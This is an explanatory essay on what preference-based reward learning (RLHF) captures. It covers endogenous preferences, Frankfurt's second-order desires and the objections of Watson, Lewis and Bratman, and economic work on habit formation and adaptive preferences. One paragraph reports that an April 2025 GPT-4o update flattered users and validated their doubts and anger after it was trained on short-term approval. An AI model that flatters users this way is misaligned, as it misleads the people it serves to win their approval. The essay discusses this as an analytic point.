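# Endogenous preferences and second-order desires as limits on learning values from stated preferences

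## What does a system learn when it learns values from stated preferences?

Many AI systems, especially chatbots, are trained partly on people's judgments about which of two outputs they like better. Engineers collect thousands of these judgments, fit a numerical score that predicts them, and then adjust the system until its outputs score highly. This is called preference-based reward learning, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It tries something, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards whatever gets a higher reward. Developers turned to people's judgments because nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful or honest answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is better.

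Systems are trained on stated preferences in the hope that they will learn something like human values. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, observes that most widely deployed systems rest on the assumption, stated or not, that a system that matches human preferences will also match human values. How good that assumption is depends on what a statement like "I like the left one better" reveals about the person who said it.

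### Stated and revealed preferences

The two main ways to find out what someone prefers are to ask them and to watch what they do. A stated preference is what a person says when asked to compare, rate or approve options. A revealed preference is a ranking inferred from what the person chooses or does. Someone who tells a survey that she likes documentaries best and then watches baking contests every evening has stated one preference and revealed another. The revealed preference is not necessarily the real one. As Li points out, behaviour can misrepresent values just as talk can, because circumstances constrain what people do and people trade one value off against another.

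RLHF learns from stated preferences, the term that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses for RLHF data. A person who clicks a thumbs-up button is answering a question about how good the output was, so the click is a stated preference. Li instead calls the preferences that developers use for alignment "revealed", which is somewhat understandable because a click is an act as well as an opinion.

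*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled the method up to modern neural networks, gave several reasons for asking people for comparisons. People can recognise a good backflip even if they could never steer a simulated robot through one. In some domains, they also found it easier to compare two clips than to give one clip an absolute score. The programs need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and having a person score all of it would be too expensive, but a score fitted to people's comparisons can be used instead. The contractors compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long and typically took three to five seconds to answer. About an hour of these answers was enough to teach the backflip.

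### From comparisons to a reward

The standard description of the pipeline for language models comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The pipeline has three steps.

1. Contractors, about 40 in all, wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate them.
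2. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. (A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons.) On these rankings the team trained a reward model: a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, its prediction of how highly people would rate that answer.
3. Finally the team trained the language model by reinforcement learning to produce answers with a high predicted reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1.

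The link between choices and numbers is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Every output gets a score $r$, and the probability that a person picks A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess's Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

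Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 80 of them choose A. The odds in favour of A are 4 to 1. Under the formula those odds equal $e^{r_A - r_B}$, so the reward difference is $\ln 4$, about 1.39. Fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make all the recorded choices, taken together, as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

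The gap of 1.39 shows that A did better than B, but not whether either was any good, since scores of 101.39 and 100 fit the votes exactly as well as 1.39 and 0. The size of the gap also depends on what is assumed about human error. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. If so, people must choose A about 83.3% of the rest of the time to produce an 80% vote for A, and the same votes imply a gap of $\ln 5$, about 1.61. The formula also does not distinguish 100 people who each waver from 80 firm supporters of A and 20 firm opponents. This matters in practice. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and that most comparisons had only one labeler because of cost.

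The reinforcement learning step can then make the system give A almost every time, even though only 80% of voters preferred it. Suppose the system starts out equally likely to give A or B, and let $\beta$ be the weight of the penalty for drifting from that starting point. The best policy under the objective gives A with odds of $4^{1/\beta}$ to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as among the voters. With $\beta = 0.1$, they are more than a million to 1.

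Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released that July, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning and says the company may train on chats users have rated with thumbs buttons. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mix of reward signals, including whether users like the answers. It reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to these signals.

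### What "what people prefer" could mean

So the system learns to produce what people say they prefer. That sounds like one target, but philosophers have pulled it apart. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six different things with which a system might align, and finds trouble with each:

- Instructions: the system does what the person tells it to do. King Midas got exactly what he asked for.
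- Expressed intentions: it does what the person means by the instruction. People can intend foolish or harmful things.
- Revealed preferences: it does what the person's behaviour shows that they prefer. Many different rankings fit the same behaviour, and addicts choose things that harm them. Some preferences are also adaptive, meaning that they have adjusted to what is available: people who have had little may come to want little.
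- Informed preferences: it does what the person would want if rational and informed. To find this out, someone has to correct the preferences that people actually show, and a well-informed person can still want to hurt others.
- Interest or well-being: it does what is objectively best for the person. Theft may be in my interest, and I am still not entitled to steal.
- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that. This leaves open which values, and who gets to pick them.

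Gabriel ends up favouring the last of these, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse. For reward learning, it matters more that stated preferences are not on his list. A comparison could be evidence for any of the six, depending on what question the person thought they were answering. Early in the InstructGPT paper, for example, Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. Near the end, with Gabriel's list in mind, they write that they align to "the inferred user intention". Both descriptions are fair, because the labelers had to guess what the person who wrote a prompt wanted and then say which output served that better. But a labeler's opinion about what a stranger meant differs somewhat from the labeler's own values, and probably differs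 more from the stranger's.

### Three assumptions

Even if a developer chooses one of Gabriel's targets, inferring a preference from a comparison relies on three assumptions that may not hold. The preference must exist before the question and independently of the system, it must stay the same between collection and use, and one ranking must capture what the person wants.

This is often harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who are critics of the approach, accept that a single reward can be adequate for buying groceries, planning a trip or doing mathematics homework, where people mostly know how to weigh price against quality or time against comfort. The method also produces outputs that people say they like. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size, and labelers who had contributed no training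 data liked InstructGPT about as much. This is evidence that the fitted preferences carry over to other people doing similar work, but it is weak evidence for the three assumptions because success was measured by another round of stated preferences.

One view is that people already have the preferences they state, and that asking measures them with some error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, explains that under the Bradley–Terry model each item has a latent strength and people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise treats the fitted function as a surrogate for a "true reward function". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue instead that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that context shapes the result. Ouyang and colleagues similarly acknowledge that the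 instructions, the paid setting and the employer's identity all influenced what their labelers preferred.

Asking many people in many ways is less likely to average out such influences when they come from the system that the answers will train. An endogenous preference is one that the market, institution or system serving it has formed or changed. Say a music service plays a man a great deal of ambient music because the licences are cheap. Six months later he likes ambient music, and he says so when the app asks him. He is sincere, but engineers who read his answer as independent evidence of what to play are partly measuring their own earlier decisions. Economists have for decades modelled tastes that change in this way. Endogenous preferences break the assumption that preferences are exogenous, meaning fixed independently of whatever serves them. Where the system's influence continues after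 data collection ends, the preferences also keep changing.

Learning a reward model from comparisons depends on people's preferences staying stable, even when new comparisons are collected during training. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses only a dataset collected beforehand, from online RLHF, which gathers further comparisons along the way. An offline reward model predicts what people preferred when they answered. Online collection helps only partly if the older answers still count. Christiano and colleagues, for example, gathered comparisons throughout training and fitted the reward to all the comparisons so far. Suppose a person chooses A over B 80% of the time in spring and 20% of the time in autumn, and answers equally often in both seasons. The pooled rate is 50% and the fitted difference is zero, so the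 reward model predicts that the person is indifferent, though they had a preference in each season. Engineers could give recent answers more weight, but they would then be deciding to favor the person's autumn preferences over the spring ones, and nothing in the data supports that decision.

OpenAI had a related problem with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model had begun to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. This suggests that users' approval in the moment was a poor guide to what the company thought they needed in the longer term, though it doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed.

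The remaining assumption is that a person's preferences form a single ranking. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry formula limits RLHF to transitive preferences that can be expressed with a single number per output. If people choose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the score gaps add up, and the formula predicts that they will choose A over C about 94% of the time. If they instead choose C over A 80% of the time, no set of scores fits, and the model can do no better than score all three equally and predict 50% for each pair. People also cannot rank some options at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. Christiano and colleagues let raters mark two clips as impossible to compare, then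 left those pairs out of the database. This seems fine for clips of simulated robots, but on harder questions it would remove exactly the cases in which the assumption fails.

*From Approximation to Emergence* treats the single-ranking formula as a local approximation and does not claim that human values are a scalar. But some of what the approximation leaves out may matter more than the rest, and one thing it leaves out is second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. Suppose a woman wants to keep watching short videos at midnight but wishes she didn't want to. If the app asks whether she liked the last video, she can truthfully press thumbs-up, and the reward model will learn to predict that she likes videos at midnight. Her wish not to want them never enters the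 data. Second-order desires, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made central to his account of what a person is, therefore break the assumption that one ranking captures what someone wants, because the woman also has an attitude towards her ranking of videos.

Developers could ask her more questions, add "being someone who does not want videos at midnight" to the list of options, and fit one larger ranking over everything. This can work formally, but it requires an exchange rate between her desire for the next video and her wish to be free of that desire, and it treats the two as competitors on a single scale. She may think that the wish has a kind of authority over the desire, however strong the desire is that night, and the size of a reward difference can't express that authority.

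## What are second-order desires, and why might they carry more authority than first-order ones?

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt (1971) thought that being able to take a view of one's own desires, as the woman with the midnight videos does, makes someone a person. He used "person" in a demanding sense that depends on how a creature's desires are arranged and has little to do with its species, so some other animal could in principle be a person, and some human beings might not be.

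### Wanting, and wanting to want

Frankfurt counts a man as having a first-order desire to leave his job even if he doesn't notice it, sincerely denies it, or wants even more to stay. Frankfurt calls the desire that moves a person to act, or would move her if she acted, her will, which can differ from what she intends. If she firmly intends to spend the evening working but watches television instead, her will that evening was the desire to watch television.

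Frankfurt illustrates second-order desires with a doctor who treats drug addicts. The doctor thinks he could help his patients more if he knew what their craving was like, so he wants to crave the drug. But he doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly make sure he can't get any once the craving starts. Giving him a dose now wouldn't satisfy any desire he currently has. Richard Jeffrey and Amartya Sen formally treated an idea similar to second-order desires in the 1970s, as a ranking of preferences.

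Suppose a man wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him this afternoon. If he reads the news instead, he hasn't got what he wanted, even though he still wants to concentrate. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, a desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will.

The doctor's case shows that someone can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition, since he wants a new desire but doesn't want his will to be any different. A person can want to have a desire that she lacks, but she can't normally want a desire to be the one that moves her unless she already has it. (Frankfurt mentions a possible exception, an admirer who wants to act on whatever desire moves his hero, without knowing what that is.) So a second-order volition is normally a wish for one existing desire to prevail over others, whereas a second-order desire may only be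 a wish to add a new one.

Frankfurt counts only second-order volitions as essential to being a person, though he admits that drawing the line there is somewhat arbitrary. He calls a creature with first-order desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. His wantons include very young children, all non-human animals that have desires and perhaps some adults, and he thinks other adults act wantonly some of the time. A wanton can work out how to get what he wants and put one desire off for the sake of another, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him.

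### Three addicts

Frankfurt illustrates this with three addicts who have the same physiological condition and all inevitably take the drug. The table compares them with the doctor.

| | Desires the drug? | Wants to desire it? | Wants that desire to move him to act? | Takes the drug? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | No | Yes | No | No |
| Unwilling addict | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Wanton addict | Yes | No view | No view | Yes |
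| Willing addict | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything to beat it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to determine what he does. This is why he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, even though the craving is one of his desires.

The wanton addict may feel the same conflict, and may even plan carefully how to get his next dose, but he doesn't care which desire wins. Frankfurt avoids calling him neutral, because that would suggest he had compared the two desires and found both acceptable.

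The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. His will isn't free, because he would take the drug whatever he thought about it. Frankfurt nevertheless holds that he takes it freely and may be responsible for doing so, because he has made the craving his own by wanting it to move him.

### Strength and authority

The unwilling addict's craving defeats his wish to refrain every time, but it seems wrong to describe him as a man who wants drugs and has some odd scruples about them. His strongest desire therefore doesn't seem to be the one that best represents him. On Frankfurt's explanation, the addict identifies with his desire to refrain, and withdraws from his craving, when he forms a second-order volition. "Authority" here means something like the right to count as what a person wants when their desires conflict, and even a weak desire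 can have it.

Frankfurt later compared the mind with the body, in a passage that T. M. Scanlon quotes. If a man's arm twitches, the movement is his in the sense that it is his arm, but he didn't do it. Frankfurt thinks a person can be passive in the same way towards some of what goes on in her mind, even though it belongs to her history. People do examine themselves with this sort of distance. In lectures on taking ourselves seriously, Frankfurt (2005) observed that they put considerable effort into finding out what they are really like and whether anything can be done about it.

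It is less clear how much the addict example proves, because most readers already think drug addiction is bad and might side with the addict's wish to stop for that reason alone. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog reverses the case. Sandra is averse to heroin, but many of her friends use it, and she wishes she could lose her aversion and join them because that would be the easiest way to fit in. If this higher-order wish were enough to decide which desires are really hers, her aversion should seem as alien as the addict's craving did, and to most people it probably doesn't. A defender of Frankfurt could reply that Sandra really wants friends and doesn't fully endorse wanting heroin, but that reply relies on something besides the order of her desires.

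Frankfurt allows that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, and that they need not express a moral view. He doesn't claim they are wiser than first-order desires, so any authority they have must come from their position above those desires or from the way the person holds them.

### Watson's objection

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why a desire's place in the hierarchy should give it authority. The unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to prevail. But this third want is also just a desire, so including it adds another contender to the conflict without giving any of them special authority. The addict might even be a wanton about his second-order desires. He could wish both to be free of his craving and to keep it, and not care which wish prevailed.

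Frankfurt could require the addict to care about his second-order desires as well. But on the account so far, caring about a desire means having another desire about it, one level up. This leads to a regress:

1. A desire is truly a person's own only if she has a higher-order desire that it move her.
2. A higher-order desire that isn't truly her own can't make another desire her own.
3. So the higher-order desire must be her own too, and by step 1 she needs a further desire above it.
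4. The same is true of that further desire, and so on without end.

Nobody has infinitely many desires about desires, so if these steps are right, nobody has any desires of her own. *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person* (Norris, 2010) and *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters) both raise a version of this problem.

Step 2 matters because people can be estranged from their second-order attitudes. In *Identity*, Bilgrami describes someone who disapproves of how much he values his professional role, because he finds that smug, and who then comes to find this disapproval prim and censorious. He regards the disapproval as a kind of neurosis, so it would be strange if it still determined what he stands for.

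One way out is to stop the regress at some level, but then Frankfurt needs a reason for stopping there. The other is to say that something besides a higher-order desire makes a desire a person's own, but then the hierarchy no longer explains second-order desires' authority. Watson (1982), in the collection *Free Will*, repeated the objection that higher-order desires have no special authority unless the person also identifies with them. He also asked whether the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might have effective second-order volitions, which is a separate worry about where such volitions come from.

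### How Frankfurt tried to stop the regress

Frankfurt had already recognized the regress in 1971. He remarked that common sense, and perhaps fatigue, keeps people from forming desires of ever higher orders, but he also thought there was a principled way to stop. When a person commits herself decisively to a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. If the man who wants to concentrate on his work is committed without reservation, and someone asks whether he also wants to want to want this, he can properly answer that the question doesn't arise.

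Watson thought that appealing to a "decisive" commitment was either inadequate or a concession. If "decisive" just means that the person refuses to form desires of a still higher order, the stopping point is arbitrary. If the commitment itself gives the desire its authority, then that authority comes from something other than a higher-order desire. People can also commit themselves directly to a course of action, such as finishing the report by Friday, without first committing themselves to one of their desires.

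In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt compared the problem to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures could keep rechecking it forever, since any check could contain a mistake. Stopping isn't arbitrary if he has a reason to think he has checked enough. Lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) interpret this as deciding that no further checking is warranted, which doesn't require judging that further checking would find no conflict. A person is wholehearted when she has settled in this way which of her desires she sides with and is no longer divided about it. She may still have cravings, and the unwilling addict can be wholehearted in opposing his.

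This shows how someone could have a reason to end a process that could otherwise go on forever. But a sum has a right answer, and repeated checks are evidence of what it is. It's harder to say what a person is checking when she asks again whether she wants to want something. If she is checking whether the thing is worth wanting, then her judgement of its worth seems to matter more than whether her desire is first-order or second-order, which is close to Watson's view. If she isn't checking anything, it's unclear why her decision to stop should have much authority.

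A person can also be estranged from their own decision. The philosopher J. David Velleman imagines a man who meets an old friend to settle a small difference, gets angrier and angrier, and parts from him on bad terms. The man later realises that, weeks before, his grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship. The resolution was in his mind, but it seems odd to say that he took a stand by making it.

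In his 1992 essay "The Faintest Passion", Frankfurt stops looking for a special act of deciding. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) describes the resulting account, in which a desire is a person's own if she has a higher-order desire that it lead all the way to action, and she is satisfied with that higher-order desire. For Frankfurt, being satisfied means having no tendency to change how things are with her. She doesn't need to approve of the higher-order desire or have any further attitude towards it. This stops the regress, because the absence of a tendency to change doesn't itself need to be endorsed.

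This is probably the best of Frankfurt's replies to the regress, but the philosopher Michael Bratman objected that someone might be satisfied with a desire only because she is depressed or exhausted. Frankfurt had tried to rule out some of these cases by saying that the absence of restlessness should come from the person's appreciation of her own condition. But if "appreciation" means judging that her condition is good enough, then his account again relies on a judgement of value.

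Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, also argues that the account fails, because it rests on the person's attitudes towards her own desires, and proposes an objective test instead. Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, accept Frankfurt's distinction between wholeheartedness and ambivalence but deny that wholeheartedness is an ideal, because ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's well-being. If they are right, a listener shouldn't assume that an ambivalent person must resolve the conflict to live well.

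The MIT notes also point out that Frankfurt later allowed that a person can identify with a desire she doesn't approve of, or with one she thinks trivial. On this view, identifying with a desire is closer to accepting it as part of oneself. This helps explain what makes a desire someone's own, but makes it harder to explain why the desire should have authority. For example, a man may accept his laziness as thoroughly his own without thinking that he should give in to it.

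### Valuing, desiring to desire, and planning

Watson proposes distinguishing desires by their source rather than their order. Some come from appetite, emotion or upbringing, and others from judging that something is worth doing. He describes a squash player who is losing humiliatingly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The player sees no value at all in hurting his opponent, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh, but he still wants to do it.

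For Watson, a person's values are the aims and principles that she would put forward, when calm and not deceiving herself, as defining a good and defensible life. These values and her factual beliefs together produce her judgements about what to do, all things considered. She acts freely to the extent that these judgements also motivate her actions. Appetite need not conflict with value, since people value a good dinner partly because they get hungry, and most would think it a loss if a capsule permanently removed their appetite.

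Watson therefore reverses Frankfurt's order of explanation. People usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires should move them. Someone who concludes that she should go to bed comes to want to go to bed, and for the same reasons she wants that desire to prevail over the desire to stay up. Her second-order volition gets its authority from her judgement about what to do. As for the regress, Watson argues that nobody can step back from all her values at once. She can reject some of them only from the standpoint of others, and if she gave up every standpoint she would no longer be an agent.

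One difficulty is that people sometimes stand behind actions that they don't judge best, as Watson conceded in a later essay, "Free Action and Free Will" (1987). Somebody might fully embrace an activity because it is thrilling, without thinking it the best thing to do and without feeling overcome by an alien force.

David Lewis, in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), kept Frankfurt's hierarchy and defined valuing something as desiring to desire it. His thoughtful addict desires a drugged haze but wants to be rid of that desire, so he doesn't value the haze. Watson holds that judging something worthwhile leads a person to want to want it, whereas Lewis holds that wanting to want it is the same thing as valuing it. Lewis can also describe Bilgrami's uneasy professional without a regress, because his definition makes a third-order desire a desire to value something, and a person can value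 one thing while wishing he valued another.

Frankfurt's doctor is a problem for the simple definition of valuing something as desiring to desire it. He wants to desire the drug, but only to understand his patients, so it would be odd to say that he values it. The natural fix is to count only cases in which someone wants the desire for its own sake. Lewis also distinguished what someone values from what is valuable, which on his theory depends on what we would value if we imagined it as fully as we could. So even someone with a clear second-order desire may poorly understand what they want to desire.

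Bratman starts from plans, which people need because they can't reconsider everything every day. They settle some matters in advance and let those decisions guide what they do later. In essays from 1996 and 2000 he applied this to desires, arguing that someone can have a policy about which desires to treat as reasons when she deliberates. The woman with the videos might adopt the policy that after eleven o'clock, being in the mood for another one doesn't count in favour of watching it. She can still have this policy even if the mood persists and she occasionally gives in.

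This lets Bratman answer Watson's question about what makes a higher-order attitude special. Such a policy connects what she does tonight with what she decided last month and what she expects to do next year, and helps make these the actions of one continuing agent. A passing wish doesn't do this, even if it is about another desire. Policies can also settle matters that judgements of value leave open. Someone who thinks lives in music and medicine would be equally worthwhile may commit herself to medicine, and from then on give her musical ambitions less weight. But someone may also keep a policy long after she would have abandoned it had she reconsidered. Bratman's requirement that the policy not conflict with the person's other policies of the same kind helps when someone is divided, but is less help when she has stopped reconsidering her policies.

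### What to listen for

Suppose the woman says to a friend, "I wish I didn't want to watch these videos at midnight." These accounts differ on what the friend should listen for next.

- On Frankfurt's 1971 account, the friend should find out whether she wants a particular desire to win. "I want to sleep, and I want that to decide it" expresses a volition. "I wonder what it would be like not to care about videos" may be no more than the doctor's sort of curiosity.
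- If wholeheartedness matters, the friend should listen for reservations, such as "although it's the only hour of the day I have to myself."
- For satisfaction, the friend needs to notice what is missing. Does she show any restlessness about her wish over the following weeks? And if she doesn't, does she seem at peace with it or merely worn out?
- Watson would have the friend ask her at lunchtime, when the urge isn't colouring her judgement, whether she thinks the hour well spent and whether she would lose anything by giving it up. Moral language isn't enough. Watson's example is someone who recoils from divorce because of upbringing while seeing no justification for staying married, and "it's wicked to waste time" could have a similar origin.
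- Lewis would have the friend ask what she would like to want instead, and why. "I'd love to be someone who looks forward to sleep" is better evidence of valuing sleep than "my boss would be happier if I liked going to bed early."
- For Bratman, what matters is how she reasons. "I don't let that count any more" is the kind of remark to look for, especially if she says it in different moods and months apart.

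These accounts can give different answers about the same person. Suppose she says instead, "It isn't a good use of my time, but I love it, and I've stopped fighting it." By Watson's 1975 standard, she doesn't value the videos enough to justify the hour. On Frankfurt's 1992 account, the desire is fully her own if she wants her love of the videos to move her and is at peace with that. On Bratman's account, the answer depends on whether she has made it a policy to count her enjoyment as a reason or has only grown tired of resisting.

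## What did economists find when they stopped taking preferences as given?

Watson asked about the citizens of *Brave New World* because their society had manufactured their desires, perhaps including their desires about desires. For most of the twentieth century, economists by convention took people's tastes as given and asked how well markets and policies satisfied them, which kept this sort of worry out of their subject.

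### Why economists took tastes as given

Welfare economists judge whether one outcome is better than another. By convention, as Sugden (2005) describes it, they judge a policy's effect on a person by that person's own preferences, provided these are coherent and reflect her considered judgement. Woodford (2017), in *Individualistic Welfare Analysis in the Age of Behavioral Science*, traces the dominance of this approach back at least to Vilfredo Pareto. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody could do better, by their own preferences, without someone else doing worse by theirs.

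*Disengaging Liberalism from Rationality* points out that preferences therefore both explain what people choose and serve as the standard for judging whether people are well served. An economist who sees a woman choose tea over coffee at the same price learns what she will probably do tomorrow and which drink is better for her.

Three theorems depend on taking preferences as given. Under suitable conditions, a competitive market has an equilibrium, every equilibrium is Pareto optimal, and any Pareto optimum can arise as an equilibrium if people start with the right endowments. None of these theorems requires people to be selfish. McPherson (1984) notes that the theory can easily accommodate people who care about strangers. It is much harder to accommodate people whose wants change, because neoclassical economics treats a person as simply a ranking of preferences.

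Economists had decent reasons for taking preferences as given. Bowles (1998), who reviews the evidence against this convention in *Endogenous Preferences*, credits it with giving economists a common framework, discouraging paternalism and reflecting how little anyone knows about where tastes come from. It also blocks lazy explanations. An economist could explain any fall in coffee sales by saying that people like coffee less, so AIER's *What preferences do you want?* describes economists as turning to changed preferences only as a last resort, after prices, incomes and regulations. But Bowles doesn't think anyone can defend the convention as realistic.

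### A coffee habit

Robert Pollak's "Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions" (1970) let past consumption change present tastes. Here is a simple version. A woman has £120 a month to spend on coffee and other treats. She has come to need half as many cups as she drank last month, and only the cups beyond that number give her any pleasure. If $x_t$ is the number of cups she drinks this month and $y_t$ is what she spends on other treats, she maximises

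$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(x_t - \tfrac{1}{2}x_{t-1}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln y_t$$

In practice, she first buys the cups she needs and then splits the remaining money equally between extra cups and other treats.

At £2 a cup, she settles at 40 cups a month. She needs 20, which cost £40, and half of the remaining £80 buys 20 more. Then the café halves its price for a year. She buys 70 cups in the first month, about 78 in the second, and nearly 80 by the end. When the price returns to £2, she needs 40 cups, which cost £80, and half of the remaining £40 buys 10 more. She therefore buys 50 cups, although a year earlier she bought 40 with the same income at the same price. In this version the extra habit fades within a few months, but until then her purchases partly reflect the café's promotion.

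She also never looks ahead. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (1971) proposed judging welfare by the long-run pattern that such habits settle into. In the long run this woman spends £80 of her £120 on coffee whatever the price, as if she had fixed tastes that always gave coffee two-thirds of her budget. Pollak later objected to using that pattern as a guide to welfare, and the example supports him. If she foresaw the habit and wanted the most satisfying steady routine, she would spend only half her budget on coffee, or 30 cups at £2, because every cup she drinks this month raises the number she needs next month. This conclusion relies on comparing her satisfaction in months when she has different habits, which is the hardest part of the subject.

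### How institutions change people

Bowles counts as a preference any lasting attribute of a person that, along with beliefs and abilities, explains what they do. This includes values and habits as well as tastes. A change in someone's behavior within an institution doesn't by itself show that the institution has changed their preferences, because they may only be responding to its incentives. For example, a waitress may be patient with customers because her manager is watching. If she also becomes more patient with her children, the job has probably changed her preferences.

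Bowles identifies five channels:

- Markets change how people see a choice. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues asked one player to divide $10 with another. Offers fell significantly when the experimenters described the division as an exchange and players had to win a trivia quiz to become the one who made the offer. Bowles knew of no evidence that such effects outlast the setting.
- Rewards can weaken the motives people already had. William Upton studied 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver. Among those who had shown strong motivation by giving before, people offered money were substantially less likely to donate.
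- Markets affect which norms pay. A reputation for trustworthiness is worth less to someone who deals briefly with strangers than to someone who meets the same few people for years.
- Jobs teach people ways of coping, which they then use elsewhere.
- Economic change alters how children learn values and from whom. As markets spread, schools took over much of the teaching that families used to do.

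The evidence is better for some of these than for others. Upton's donors may have changed their minds only about giving blood for money, whereas Robert Karasek's study of Swedish workers comes closer to Bowles's standard. Karasek followed them from 1968 to 1974, when employers were experimenting with how they organised jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive or more active changed in the same direction in their leisure and in politics. He found this in eight of nine subgroups, after controlling for education and family background. Because he studied changes in the jobs themselves, the result is harder to explain by passive people choosing passive work.

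Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer found something similar in the laboratory. Groups of five played a game in which each player did best by contributing nothing to a common pool, though everyone did better if all contributed. Other groups played a version that assigned payoffs at random, so that contributing the maximum was also in each player's own interest. After eight rounds, all the groups played seven rounds of the ordinary game. Among groups that had been free to talk, players who had started with the random-payoff version contributed significantly less than those who had started with the ordinary game. Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that these players had never needed to think about fairness, because contributing had already served their own interest. Seven rounds is a short time, though, and Bowles admits that nobody knew how long traits like these last after the original environment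 is gone. He also thought that few of his five channels had evidence that would convince a committed sceptic.

A preference can also be common without serving the people who have it. In Bowles's model of cultural change, people copy those who do well, but they also copy whatever is popular. If a share $p$ of the population has taste $x$ and the rest have taste $y$, the shares stop changing when

$$\frac{\alpha\sigma(p-k)}{1-\alpha} = b_y - b_x$$

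Here $b_x$ and $b_y$ are how well people with tastes $x$ and $y$ do, $\alpha$ is the weight on conformity, $\sigma$ is the strength of its pull, and $k$ is the share at which conformity favours neither taste. With $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$, $\sigma = 1$ and $k = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the share of people with taste $x$ can stay at 70% even though they do 0.2 worse than people with taste $y$.

### Sour grapes

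In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster wrote about people who stop wanting what they can't get. In the fable that gives the book its title, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare means getting what one prefers, the fox has lost nothing, and whoever put the grapes out of reach has done him no harm. Elster thought this was a serious problem for any theory that judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants.

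Elster objected to only some of the preferences that fit a person's circumstances. A Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want less is planning his own character. The fox's preference is adaptive in Elster's sense because it changes to reduce his frustration, without his deciding to change it. Elster noticed that people who plan their characters usually learn to think better of what they have, while adaptive preferences usually make people think worse of what they lack. Preferences can also come from learning, which differs from both. Someone who has lived in both a village and a city, and prefers the village, may be drawing on experience. If someone has never been able to leave the village and would come to prefer the city soon after moving there, her present preference is weaker evidence about where she would be better off.

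Deliberate adjustment of preferences is also a problem for economists. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, show that rational people who understand how their tastes form will generally cultivate tastes for what they expect to be cheap. Someone who expects concert tickets to become expensive may take up hiking. Economists traditionally treat a good match between what people want and what the economy supplies as a sign that the economy is responding to people, but people adjusting their wants to the economy could equally have produced that match.

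### Two states that approve of themselves

Suppose a streaming service can feature either A or B, and people come to like whichever they see more. The numbers show how much a typical viewer values each.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes formed by A | 10 | 6 |
| Tastes formed by B | 5 | 9 |

Viewers prefer whichever option the service features, A or B, by 4 and would object to a switch. In either case, the service can run an honest survey and find that it is giving people what they want. Someone who uses present tastes to judge a switch from A to B will advise against it, while someone who judges it a year after it happened will say it was a good idea.

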